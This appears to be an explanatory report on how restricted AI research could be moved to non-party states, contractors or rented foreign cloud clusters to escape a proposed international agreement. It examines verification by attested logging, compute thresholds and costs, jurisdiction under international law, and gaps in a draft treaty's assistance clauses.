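# Offshoring restricted AI research to non-party states, contractors and foreign cloud providers

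## What does it mean to offshore restricted AI research?

Offshoring restricted AI research means moving some or all of it to a country or company that an international agreement does not cover. Research is restricted if the agreement bans it or allows it only under monitoring. The agreement binds only the states that join it, called parties, and each party must then bind the people and firms under its authority. A laboratory in a state that has not joined, called a non-party, may lawfully run an experiment that the agreement forbids in party states. A party, or a firm based in one, may therefore be tempted to have its experiments run there.

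No agreement restricting AI research is in force. There are a few draft treaties and verification studies, and older rules on weapons technology and computer chips raise the same difficulty.

### Why some researchers want a treaty

The proposals come mainly from people who fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. It was written by members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that building superintelligence with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train an AI model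 and restrict research that makes AI more capable or training more efficient.

The cap would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After four years, the same capability would need only one eighty-first of the computation, so a cap that once stopped a dangerous model would no longer stop it. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at once. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover computation, algorithms and data together, since an advance in one can make up for a limit on another.

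Automated AI research, in which AI agents write the code, run the experiments or choose the next steps, makes offshoring a more urgent concern. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which such agents produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The independent forecasts they cite give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for this kind of automation. Automation also makes research easier to offshore. A human research group is hard to move because its members have families and need visas, but an AI agent is software, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can set up the same research staff in another country.

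Scher and colleagues, who advocate restricting AI research, call limits on research "normally a bad idea" and accept that theirs would forgo useful AI and create powers that governments could abuse. They think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the limits. Experts disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and the majority put it lower.

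### How attested logs would verify a restriction

Verification is how the members of an agreement assess one another's compliance. Harack, Trager and colleagues centre it on AI chips in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because chips are physical objects and so are easier to control than data or algorithms. Satellites and spies can show roughly how much computing power a rival is building, but not reliably what the rival computes with it, so verifying its use requires the cooperation of the state under inspection.

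Attested logging is one form that cooperation could take. A state declares a data centre and gathers its AI chips there. Instruments inside record which models run on the chips, what code the AI agents write and which experiments they launch. The system computes a short digital fingerprint of each record and signs it with a secret key. If somebody later edits the record, an inspector can see that it no longer matches its fingerprint. The inspector also compares the log with what the state declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement proposals, describes monitoring chip activity as a way to catch forbidden work as it runs, and auditing declared training runs as a way to catch false declarations afterwards.

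*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the recorder at the connection between the data centre and the outside world, so the whole cluster can be covered without putting a recorder on every chip. Automated research is probably easier to log than human research, because each step an agent takes passes through a machine, while people can develop ideas away from a computer.

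These tools are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms for research restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some of them are not ready either. Even a finished system would cover only the sites where its recorders are installed. A flawless log from a declared data centre would not rule out the same experiment running that day on chips in a non-party state.

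### The political position at the end of 2026

Governments are a long way from such a treaty. As reported, none of the recent US arrangements with China or with AI firms forbids a line of research. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they will use it to exchange testing practices, alongside a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and the US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts their next meeting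 in mid-December. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". His administration also has a voluntary accord with six AI firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The firms have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

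### Three routes abroad

Much depends on jurisdiction, the reach of a state's legal authority. The MIRI draft requires a party to stop work towards superintelligence within its own jurisdiction, but MIRI's *Summary* notes that the party has no duty to enforce the ban on non-signatories. The draft's clauses on assistance to foreign projects apply more broadly.

Picture a firm in a party state, the home state, whose law forbids a certain line of research on training methods. A non-party, the host state, has no such law. The firm could own a subsidiary there, pay a contract research firm there, or rent a cluster of chips there. In the usual case the position is this:

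| | Foreign subsidiary | Contract research firm | Rented foreign cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The subsidiary | The contractor | The firm itself, at home |
| Who owns the chips | The subsidiary, or a provider it rents from | The contractor, or a provider it rents from | The cloud provider |
| Who holds the results | The subsidiary on paper, though its parent can call for them | The client, if the contract says so; the contractor keeps the know-how | The firm, though its files sit on the provider's machines |
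| Which state has authority | The host state over the subsidiary, the home state over the parent | The host state over the contractor, the home state over the client | The home state over the firm and its staff, the host state over the data centre |

A subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent company. The host state's courts and police have authority over the subsidiary's offices, and the home state normally has no right to send an inspector. But the home state can order the parent, which owns the subsidiary and appoints its directors, to stop the work or hand over the records. It can also write laws that apply to a company based on who owns it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, did this in a November 2026 rule on chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the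 rule covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other places.

A client holds no shares in a contract research firm and appoints none of its directors, so the home state cannot reach the contractor through ownership. The client and contractor are linked by a contract, payments and the delivery of results. The client's side of each is in the home state, which can therefore forbid the client to commission the work and can look for the payments, but cannot compel the contractor to answer questions.

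Renting computing power sends only the computation abroad and leaves the people at home, where their own government can question them. Lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's client note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips, software or technology. More states can claim authority over renting than over the other routes, since the provider may have its headquarters in a third country and yet another country may claim authority over the chips because they contain its technology. The United States makes such a claim in the November rule, which requires a foreign data centre that already has the chips to get American permission before it starts to supply large amounts of computing power to a covered company. Automated research makes renting more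 useful to an evader, because the agents run on the rented chips and fewer staff are needed at home.

The routes can also be combined. A subsidiary or contractor can rent chips from a cloud provider. When a contractor rents them for a client, the provider's customer records may show only the contractor's name.

### Who moves the work, and why

The same foreign laboratory can serve quite different purposes, and the remedy depends on the purpose.

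A government may offshore research to evade an agreement it has signed. It opens its declared data centres to inspectors but has the forbidden work done in a friendly non-party state, perhaps through a firm that looks private. Its own police and courts are then no help, because the government that commands them is the offender. The other parties, their intelligence services and whistleblowers have to detect the violation. Scher and colleagues warn that the agreement they propose could fail because of countries outside it or covert state-backed projects in countries inside it. A government that offshores its research combines these risks by backing a covert project in a country outside the agreement.

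A firm may instead be evading its own government. The home state then has a strong reason to investigate, and it can search premises, demand accounts and prosecute. To outsiders, this can look much like evasion by the government itself. For example, historians still dispute how much Pakistan's government knew about the network through which the metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology abroad.

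The third possibility is that a firm moves openly because the law allows it. Because the firm hides nothing, stopping it would take a change in the law rather than better detection. For example, an American rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, without specifying whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips then rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. The customers could argue that this was legal because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

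BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop firms circumventing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to The National Law Review, BIS also takes the position that the 2023 rule had already prohibited renting chips in such data centres. Officials may now regard companies as violators even if those companies believed they were acting openly and lawfully. The case is only loosely parallel to a treaty, because one country's law was aimed at another country's firms. But a treaty that bans research "within a party's jurisdiction" and does not mention rented chips abroad would invite the same argument about whether renting them is prohibited.

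### Why secret offshoring would damage trust

In reply to the objection that some countries would never join the agreement, MIRI's Technical Governance Team writes that parties could secretly collaborate with non-signatories, for example by offshoring their research to "unmonitored areas". It thinks this would raise the risk of covert programmes and unravel the agreement by undermining trust and cooperation.

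Even if the United States and China both opened their data centres and the logs were clean, neither could tell from the logs whether the other had stopped the research or moved it. Scher and colleagues expect similar suspicion about chips at home, predicting that each power will assume the other is hiding some. Research moved to a non-party state would be in a place where inspectors have no right of entry. MIRI believes that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so it gives great weight to even a small chance of a hidden programme. States that learn of such a programme and doubt that they can stop it may abandon compliance and join the race. Parties might also do so on a mistaken suspicion, so the possibility of offshoring could damage an agreement even if everybody was keeping it.

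MIRI adds that monitoring costs and the possible emigration of researchers make this worse. In the early years, there are many non-parties to monitor and few parties to share the cost. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and MIRI thinks that even a few departures could disproportionately strengthen a non-party's programme.

All this is a prediction by MIRI, which wants a treaty that nobody has signed, and it assumes that hidden research abroad could make progress. But MIRI also argues that an agreement can work without universal membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, because a laboratory without many chips could not train frontier models in a reasonable time. It concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel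 the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take a state with little computing power many years.

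## What would a foreign site need to continue the research?

A research group needs computer chips, electricity, a trained model to start from, code, data, money and people. Only the chips and electricity have to be in the host country, and a client who rents from a cloud provider there can use what the provider already has. Everything else can be supplied remotely over a network, including much of the labour if AI agents do it.

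### Which inputs can cross a border over a network

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. A one-gigabit connection can transfer that in a little over two hours, and the code that trains and runs the model is far smaller. Often nobody has to send weights abroad, because some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people using published weights, so their draft limits how much further training the models may receive.

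Training data can be moved the same way. A site can also make its own by putting questions to a stronger model, then train on the answers, a method called distillation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, for this purpose.

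Money also crosses borders easily, but it leaves bank records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list financial records, customs data on chips and a site's power use among the evidence that governments could monitor. Customs data is less useful when the chips are rented, since the provider imported them in its own name, perhaps years earlier. Power use is easier to notice at larger sites. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 16 of them draw up to about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car, and a thousand draw up to 0.7 megawatts before cooling. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy readings may reveal only large violations.

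### How much computation different runs take

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the MIRI draft, parties would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. Models that existed when the agreement took effect could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, but anything larger would be monitored as a covered chip cluster. A site in a non-party state would not be bound by these rules, but the thresholds are a convenient gauge of what a given number of chips can do.

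An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real jobs reach only part of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (16 × 990 trillion × 0.4). They reach 10²² FLOP in 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and need a hundred times as long to reach 10²⁴.

Renting the chips is cheap by industry standards. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the October price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and $3.53 at the median of 36 advertised rates.

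| Training run | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7 hours | 7,000 | $19,000 to $25,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit on further training of older models) | 6 months | 3 days | 70,000 | $190,000 to $250,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban begins) | 5 years | 29 days | 700,000 | $1.9 million to $2.5 million |

These times depend heavily on the assumed arithmetic precision and utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation, and get 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 15 to 35% for most training at two Chinese developers. At 20% utilisation, every time and price in the table would double. Even on the most favourable figures, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP with 16 chips is impractical, which is one reason Scher and colleagues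 drew the line there.

A site could rent a thousand chips and complete a training run at the banned level in a month for about $2 million. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much computation. A thousand H100s could repeat its training in about three months for $6 million to $7 million, if the site already had the training recipe. Rental prices in China are similar. A buyer in Beijing bid 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server in October, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. That is about $2.30 per chip-hour for a server with the usual eight chips.

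### Why automated research changes the sum

The table prices a single training run that works the first time. Before a developer trains a model for release, it runs experiments at many sizes, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three developers' spending on computation for research and development went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million at the Chinese developer Z.ai, and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. Without its video models, MiniMax's share was about 12%. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. The sample is also small, at three firms.

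The share that goes to inference, meaning the running of a finished model, is harder to establish. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments rather than inference or final training. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports of about $9.7 billion in total expenses for 2025, including $4.1 billion for training. The rest includes both staff and inference for customers. An offshore research site would have no customers, so it could use all its chips for research.

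A training threshold would not cover much of that research. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights. An AI agent that reads papers, writes code or analyses results uses a finished model without adjusting its weights, so its computation does not count towards either limit. Small experiments do adjust weights, but each one normally counts as a separate run. A thousand H100s need 29 days for one run of 10²⁴ FLOP. In that time they could instead complete a hundred experiments of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval even in a party state. Scher and colleagues close part of this gap by counting a large search over training settings as a training run. Their separate ban on research applies at any scale, but counting FLOP would not reveal a breach.

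Agents also reduce the number of people a site needs. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This spending indicates how quickly a leading laboratory has adopted agents, but not how much human work they replace. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing now supports almost 1.8 times as much agent work. All the spending splits above predate most of this growth. A site built around agents would probably devote much more of its computing capacity to inference than OpenAI did in 2024.

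A method that improves a small model may fail on a large one, so a site with few chips could find promising ideas and still need a bigger cluster to test them. The findings would amount to some code and a few pages of results, which are easy to send home but would be risky to use there. Under the draft, any declared run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of restricted research. A party that wanted to exploit an offshore discovery at scale would therefore need a second, much larger hidden site.

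### How many researchers matter

A foreign site would still need people to choose its goals and judge its results. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. If that is right, governments could keep track of a large share of these people, and a site would struggle to recruit in secret.

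Both numbers have a weak basis. Scher and colleagues got the larger one by adding up the names credited in six companies' model announcements and papers, which ranged from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. They raised the total from 2,708 to 5,000 to allow for firms such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. Companies differ in whom they credit, so a long list may include people with minor roles. The only evidence they cite for the smaller number is an interview in which David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model.

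Wider definitions of skilled staff give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues think that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The number who could run a useful offshore site depends on how much expertise AI agents supply, which nobody has measured. Scher and colleagues also concede that work on an alternative to today's methods might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. A shortage of skilled staff may limit frontier training now, but it is likely to matter less as agents improve.

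### Where the chips are, and who might host them

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, a chart of Epoch data to August 2026, attributes nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models to the United States and China. It assigns each model to the countries associated with it, but the model's chips may be elsewhere. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle, and that another Chinese developer has discussed clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe. Either would be much larger than the thousand-chip site in the table.

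The famous laboratories do not hold most of the world's chips. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier AI. Some of the rest can be rented at short notice. In November, Asian data centres that had expected Chinese tenants were trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

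Any list of countries that would stay outside an agreement is guesswork. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. A useful host for AI research would need working data centres as well as a reason to stay out. Southeast Asian states have the data centres, but they depend on American chips, and the US government said in November that shipments of advanced chips to four of them would require its permission. An isolated state such as North Korea has less to lose by refusing to join, but probably has little computing capacity to rent out.

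The states more likely to stay out are those strong enough to resist pressure and rich enough to have large data centres already. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with substantial economic and military resources, will join only if it suits their interests. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its disputed status complicates membership. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

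### Does a shortage of chips make offshoring hard?

Chips are scarce. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and capacity available without a long contract sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Nvidia said in November that its chips at cloud providers were fully in use and that some customers were paying up to double to renew leases on older chips, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

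For a small site, though, scarcity mostly makes compute more expensive. At twice October's transaction price, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would still cost less than $4 million. The thousand H100s the site would need are also a very small share of what the industry produces. Epoch's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, two thousand times what the site would need.

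A shortage of computation prevents a small site from competing at the frontier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI argues in an essay that borrowing the leaders' ideas probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap in computation. The follower has to work out which ideas are useful and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, during which the leaders advance again. But this argument assumes that the leaders keep advancing. Under an effective agreement they would have stopped, so a slow site could catch up even if it took years.

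Better algorithms also make each chip more useful over time. If the threefold yearly gain continued, the training run that takes 16 H100s five years today would take them 20 months after one year of progress, under seven months after two, and about three weeks after four. At that point, a set of chips small enough to escape monitoring in a party state could produce a model as capable as one banned today. MIRI lists this trend among the core challenges for verification. Another is distributed training, which could let several small clusters do the work of one large one.

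The threefold rate is an average from years when thousands of researchers worked openly with growing supplies of chips. A ban that stopped most of that work would presumably slow progress, and an offshore site would have to find many of the improvements itself, through experiments that also need chips. The four-year figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. It could still be an overestimate if somebody found another improvement as large as the transformer.

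Parties could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possibility. But smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. For sites under 10,000, they rely on domestic authorities to help with the search, which a non-party state would have no duty to do. A 1,000-chip cluster in such a state could complete a run at the banned level every month, and outsiders might not notice.

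## What would an agreement forbid its parties to do abroad?

A non-party state that hosts a cluster for restricted AI research would not breach the agreement, because it is not bound by it. A party could be in breach if it ran the cluster, paid for it or let its own people use it. Whether it is depends on how far a state may apply its law abroad, and on how the agreement requires each party to use that power.

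### When may a state regulate conduct abroad?

International law lets a state apply its laws on several grounds. The main one is territory, which covers anyone's conduct within the state's borders. A second is nationality. A state may regulate its own citizens anywhere, so it could make banned AI research a crime for them even in a non-party state. Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate foreign conduct that does substantial harm at home. American courts have applied this doctrine since the 1940s to foreign cartels whose agreements affected American imports. The protective principle covers foreign acts against a state's security or basic functions, such as forging its currency.

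A government that shares MIRI's belief that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone could claim jurisdiction over any laboratory in the world under the effects principle or the protective principle. Other states would probably resist, because the harm is only a forecast and the same reasoning would let any government regulate foreigners whose work it considered dangerous. Nationality is a safer basis for jurisdiction.

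A state's right to make rules for people abroad does not allow it to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A home state that outlawed research by its citizens abroad would have to wait for them to return, seize their property at home or ask the host to extradite them. Extradition treaties generally cover only acts that are crimes in both countries, and this research would usually be legal in a non-party state.

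A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, although Belgium said Belgians owned most of the shares. A subsidiary incorporated in a non-party state is therefore usually a foreign person, even if a firm in a party state owns all of it. A branch office has the firm's nationality because it is legally part of the firm.

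Governments sometimes legislate for foreign subsidiaries. In 1982 the United States forbade the foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Sensor Nederland, an American company's subsidiary in the Netherlands, cited the ban as its reason for not delivering an order. A court in The Hague ruled that Sensor was a Dutch company, that neither the effects doctrine nor the protective principle justified the ban, and that Sensor had to deliver. A host state that opposed an AI agreement could shield a local subsidiary in the same way, though the home state would keep its authority over the parent company.

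### Why does the treaty not bind the host state?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party state without its consent. Unless the UN Security Council imposes a binding duty on all states, the parties can only persuade or pressure a non-party state that hosts restricted research.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China sign while some states with much less, but not negligible, capacity stay outside. He points out that a non-signatory's progress could also give a party a legal reason to leave. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal, under strict conditions, after an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this would probably apply if a non-signatory had a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

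A party that leaves the agreement can then lawfully host restricted research itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must remove or disable its covered chip clusters. Finke recommends only four months, roughly the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that parties can respond to a rival outside the agreement. The shorter period would give the remaining parties less time to make sure that a departing state had given up its chips.

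### What does the draft treaty forbid abroad?

The draft sets no geographical limit on its rules for a party's own conduct. Under Article IV, a party promises not to conduct training runs above the limits, and under Article VIII(3) it promises not to conduct banned research. A party could breach both articles through a government laboratory it runs in a non-party state.

For everyone else, a party's duties apply only within its jurisdiction. A party must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits, and it must prohibit and prevent banned research by such entities. The draft does not define jurisdiction. The term could cover everyone a state may lawfully regulate, including its citizens abroad, or only the people and firms in its territory. Scher and colleagues seem to mean territory, because their notes describe a company "in one jurisdiction" that hires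 an employee in a second. On that reading, neither article covers a subsidiary or contractor in a non-party state.

A firm that rents chips abroad is in a different position because it stays at home. Article IV depends on who conducts a training run, so a run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal for the firm wherever the chips were. Some smaller runs need the approval of inspectors, who must be physically present at the training facility. A non-party has no duty to admit them, and unless it did, the firm could not lawfully use the rented cluster for these runs either.

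The draft's do-not-assist clause, Article VIII(4), forbids parties to assist, encourage or share banned research, and it has no territorial limit. Forbidden assistance includes funding, procuring, hosting and supervising the work, as well as teaching, publishing and supplying controlled tools or chips. It is the most important clause for subsidiaries and contractors because it covers what the home side contributes even when the laboratory itself is out of reach.

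The clause has two gaps. First, it covers banned research but not controlled research, which a party must monitor only within its own jurisdiction. A firm could therefore pay a foreign laboratory to do controlled research unmonitored. Second, the clause covers research but not training. If a contractor used only familiar methods in a training run above the limit, its client might argue that no banned research had taken place. The other parties would then have to rely on Article I, a general promise not to engage in activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Drafters could close both gaps by extending the clause to unmonitored controlled research and to training runs above the limits.

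Under Article VI, parties must also normally refuse to sell or transfer AI chips to non-party states or to entities outside a party state. A firm's own subsidiary in a non-party state would count as an outside entity, so the firm normally could not ship it a cluster. The rule would not affect chips already in non-party states.

### A company, a researcher and a cluster in three countries

Scher and colleagues explain Article VIII(4) with an example in which a company in one country employs someone in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Suppose the research is banned and the chips are in a cluster of a thousand H100s. The company's country would be responsible for the payments and supervision, and the researcher's country for the research itself, because the researcher is there. The chips' country would be responsible for hosting the work, and Article V would also require it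 to declare and monitor the cluster.

| Countries in the agreement | What they must stop | What the agreement leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Company's only | Payments and supervision | The researcher and the data centre, for any other client |
| Researcher's only | The researcher's work | The company and the data centre, with a researcher elsewhere |
| Chips' only | Use of the cluster | The company and the researcher, with chips elsewhere |
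| Company's and researcher's | Payments, supervision and the researcher's work | The data centre, for clients from non-parties |
| Company's and chips' | Payments, supervision and use of the cluster | The researcher, with a new employer and other chips |
| Researcher's and chips' | The researcher's work and use of the cluster | The company, with a new researcher and other chips |
| All three | Every part of the project | Nothing |

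A single party in the chain has a duty to break it, but the others can look for a replacement. How much breaking the chain helps depends on which part is hardest to replace. A company with money and a research plan may be harder to replace than one employee. Automated research could remove the second country from the chain, leaving only two governments with a possible duty to act.

An employer acts through its employees, so the company's country could say that the company itself is conducting banned research and apply Article VIII(3). If the company hired an independent contractor instead, its country would have to rely on the assistance ban.

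### Do the duties travel with people and firms?

The table assumes that each country must stop private companies and people from helping, as Scher and colleagues intend. They write that Article VIII(4) should hold each state responsible for "prohibiting and preventing the individual activities". MIRI's later commentary goes further, describing obligations that "travel with people and organizations" and make it unlawful for "Parties and their persons" to enable banned research anywhere.

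The article itself is narrower, because it opens with "Parties to the Agreement must not assist", and the parties are states. A duty on a state does not normally create a crime for individuals until the state passes a law. Article VIII(3) requires parties to prohibit private entities from doing banned research, but it does not mention private help for such research abroad. Read literally, the draft lets a private company fund banned research at a foreign laboratory, even though a government could not.

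An international tribunal might read the clause more broadly, because treaty interpretation takes account of purpose. But a firm accused of offshoring would still have a good argument, especially in a criminal court, where judges are reluctant to convict people of an offence that no law spells out.

MIRI also wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-party state. A party could create that risk by using its authority over its nationals, but no article requires it to. Article IX requires each party to penalise "domestic researchers and organizations", a phrase that hardly fits someone who has emigrated. Article X protects whistleblowers, including contractors and suppliers, and encourages but does not oblige parties to look for dangerous work in non-party states. Article XII permits measures against projects in non-party states but does not require a party to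 prosecute its own nationals.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also has no clause on nationals abroad. It would have let the international agency monitor the employment and "whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted topics. The later draft would let the agency monitor only their employment, so it would be slightly less likely to reveal that a researcher had moved.

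Both versions suggest in a footnote that states could treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That would not automatically solve the problem, because the International Criminal Court can normally act only when the crime takes place in a member state or the accused is a national of one, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

The earlier version describes its authors as "not well-versed in international law", so the gap is probably unfinished drafting rather than a deliberate choice. One added sentence requiring each party to prohibit assistance by anyone in its territory and by its nationals anywhere would close most of the gap.

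### How do existing weapons treaties word the duty?

The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines these elements. In Article I, each state promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. "Anyone" includes private persons. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), explains that a state may not aid a forbidden activity by individuals, groups or another state.

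Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to forbid people and companies in its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Private persons therefore may not assist with chemical weapons. Pakistan's implementing ordinance, reproduced on the human rights website Derechos, puts the words "No person shall" before the convention's list of forbidden acts, which includes assistance. Each party must also apply its criminal law on these acts to its nationals anywhere in the world.

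That last duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. It would apply to a director or engineer with a party's passport, but not to a foreign subsidiary. If a contractor's staff were all nationals of non-parties, neither the contractor nor its staff would be covered.

The convention also depends on each party to pass its own laws, which takes time. In November 2005, eight years after the convention took effect, its members declared it imperative that states which had not met their Article VII obligations do so without delay, according to the *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) from the OPCW, which oversees the convention. A similar delay would be more serious for AI if algorithms kept improving in the meantime. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives parties 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities but sets no deadline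 for criminal laws.

Some of the convention's duties also cover places abroad that a party controls. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* describes a duty to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes within a party's territory or anywhere else under its "jurisdiction or control". Adding "control" to the AI draft would help with a private laboratory on a party's military base abroad, where the extent of its jurisdiction might be disputed.

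Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids transfers of biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance covers only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. An AI treaty that copied this wording would forbid a party from sharing restricted methods with anyone, but might allow it to pay a private contractor abroad to develop them.

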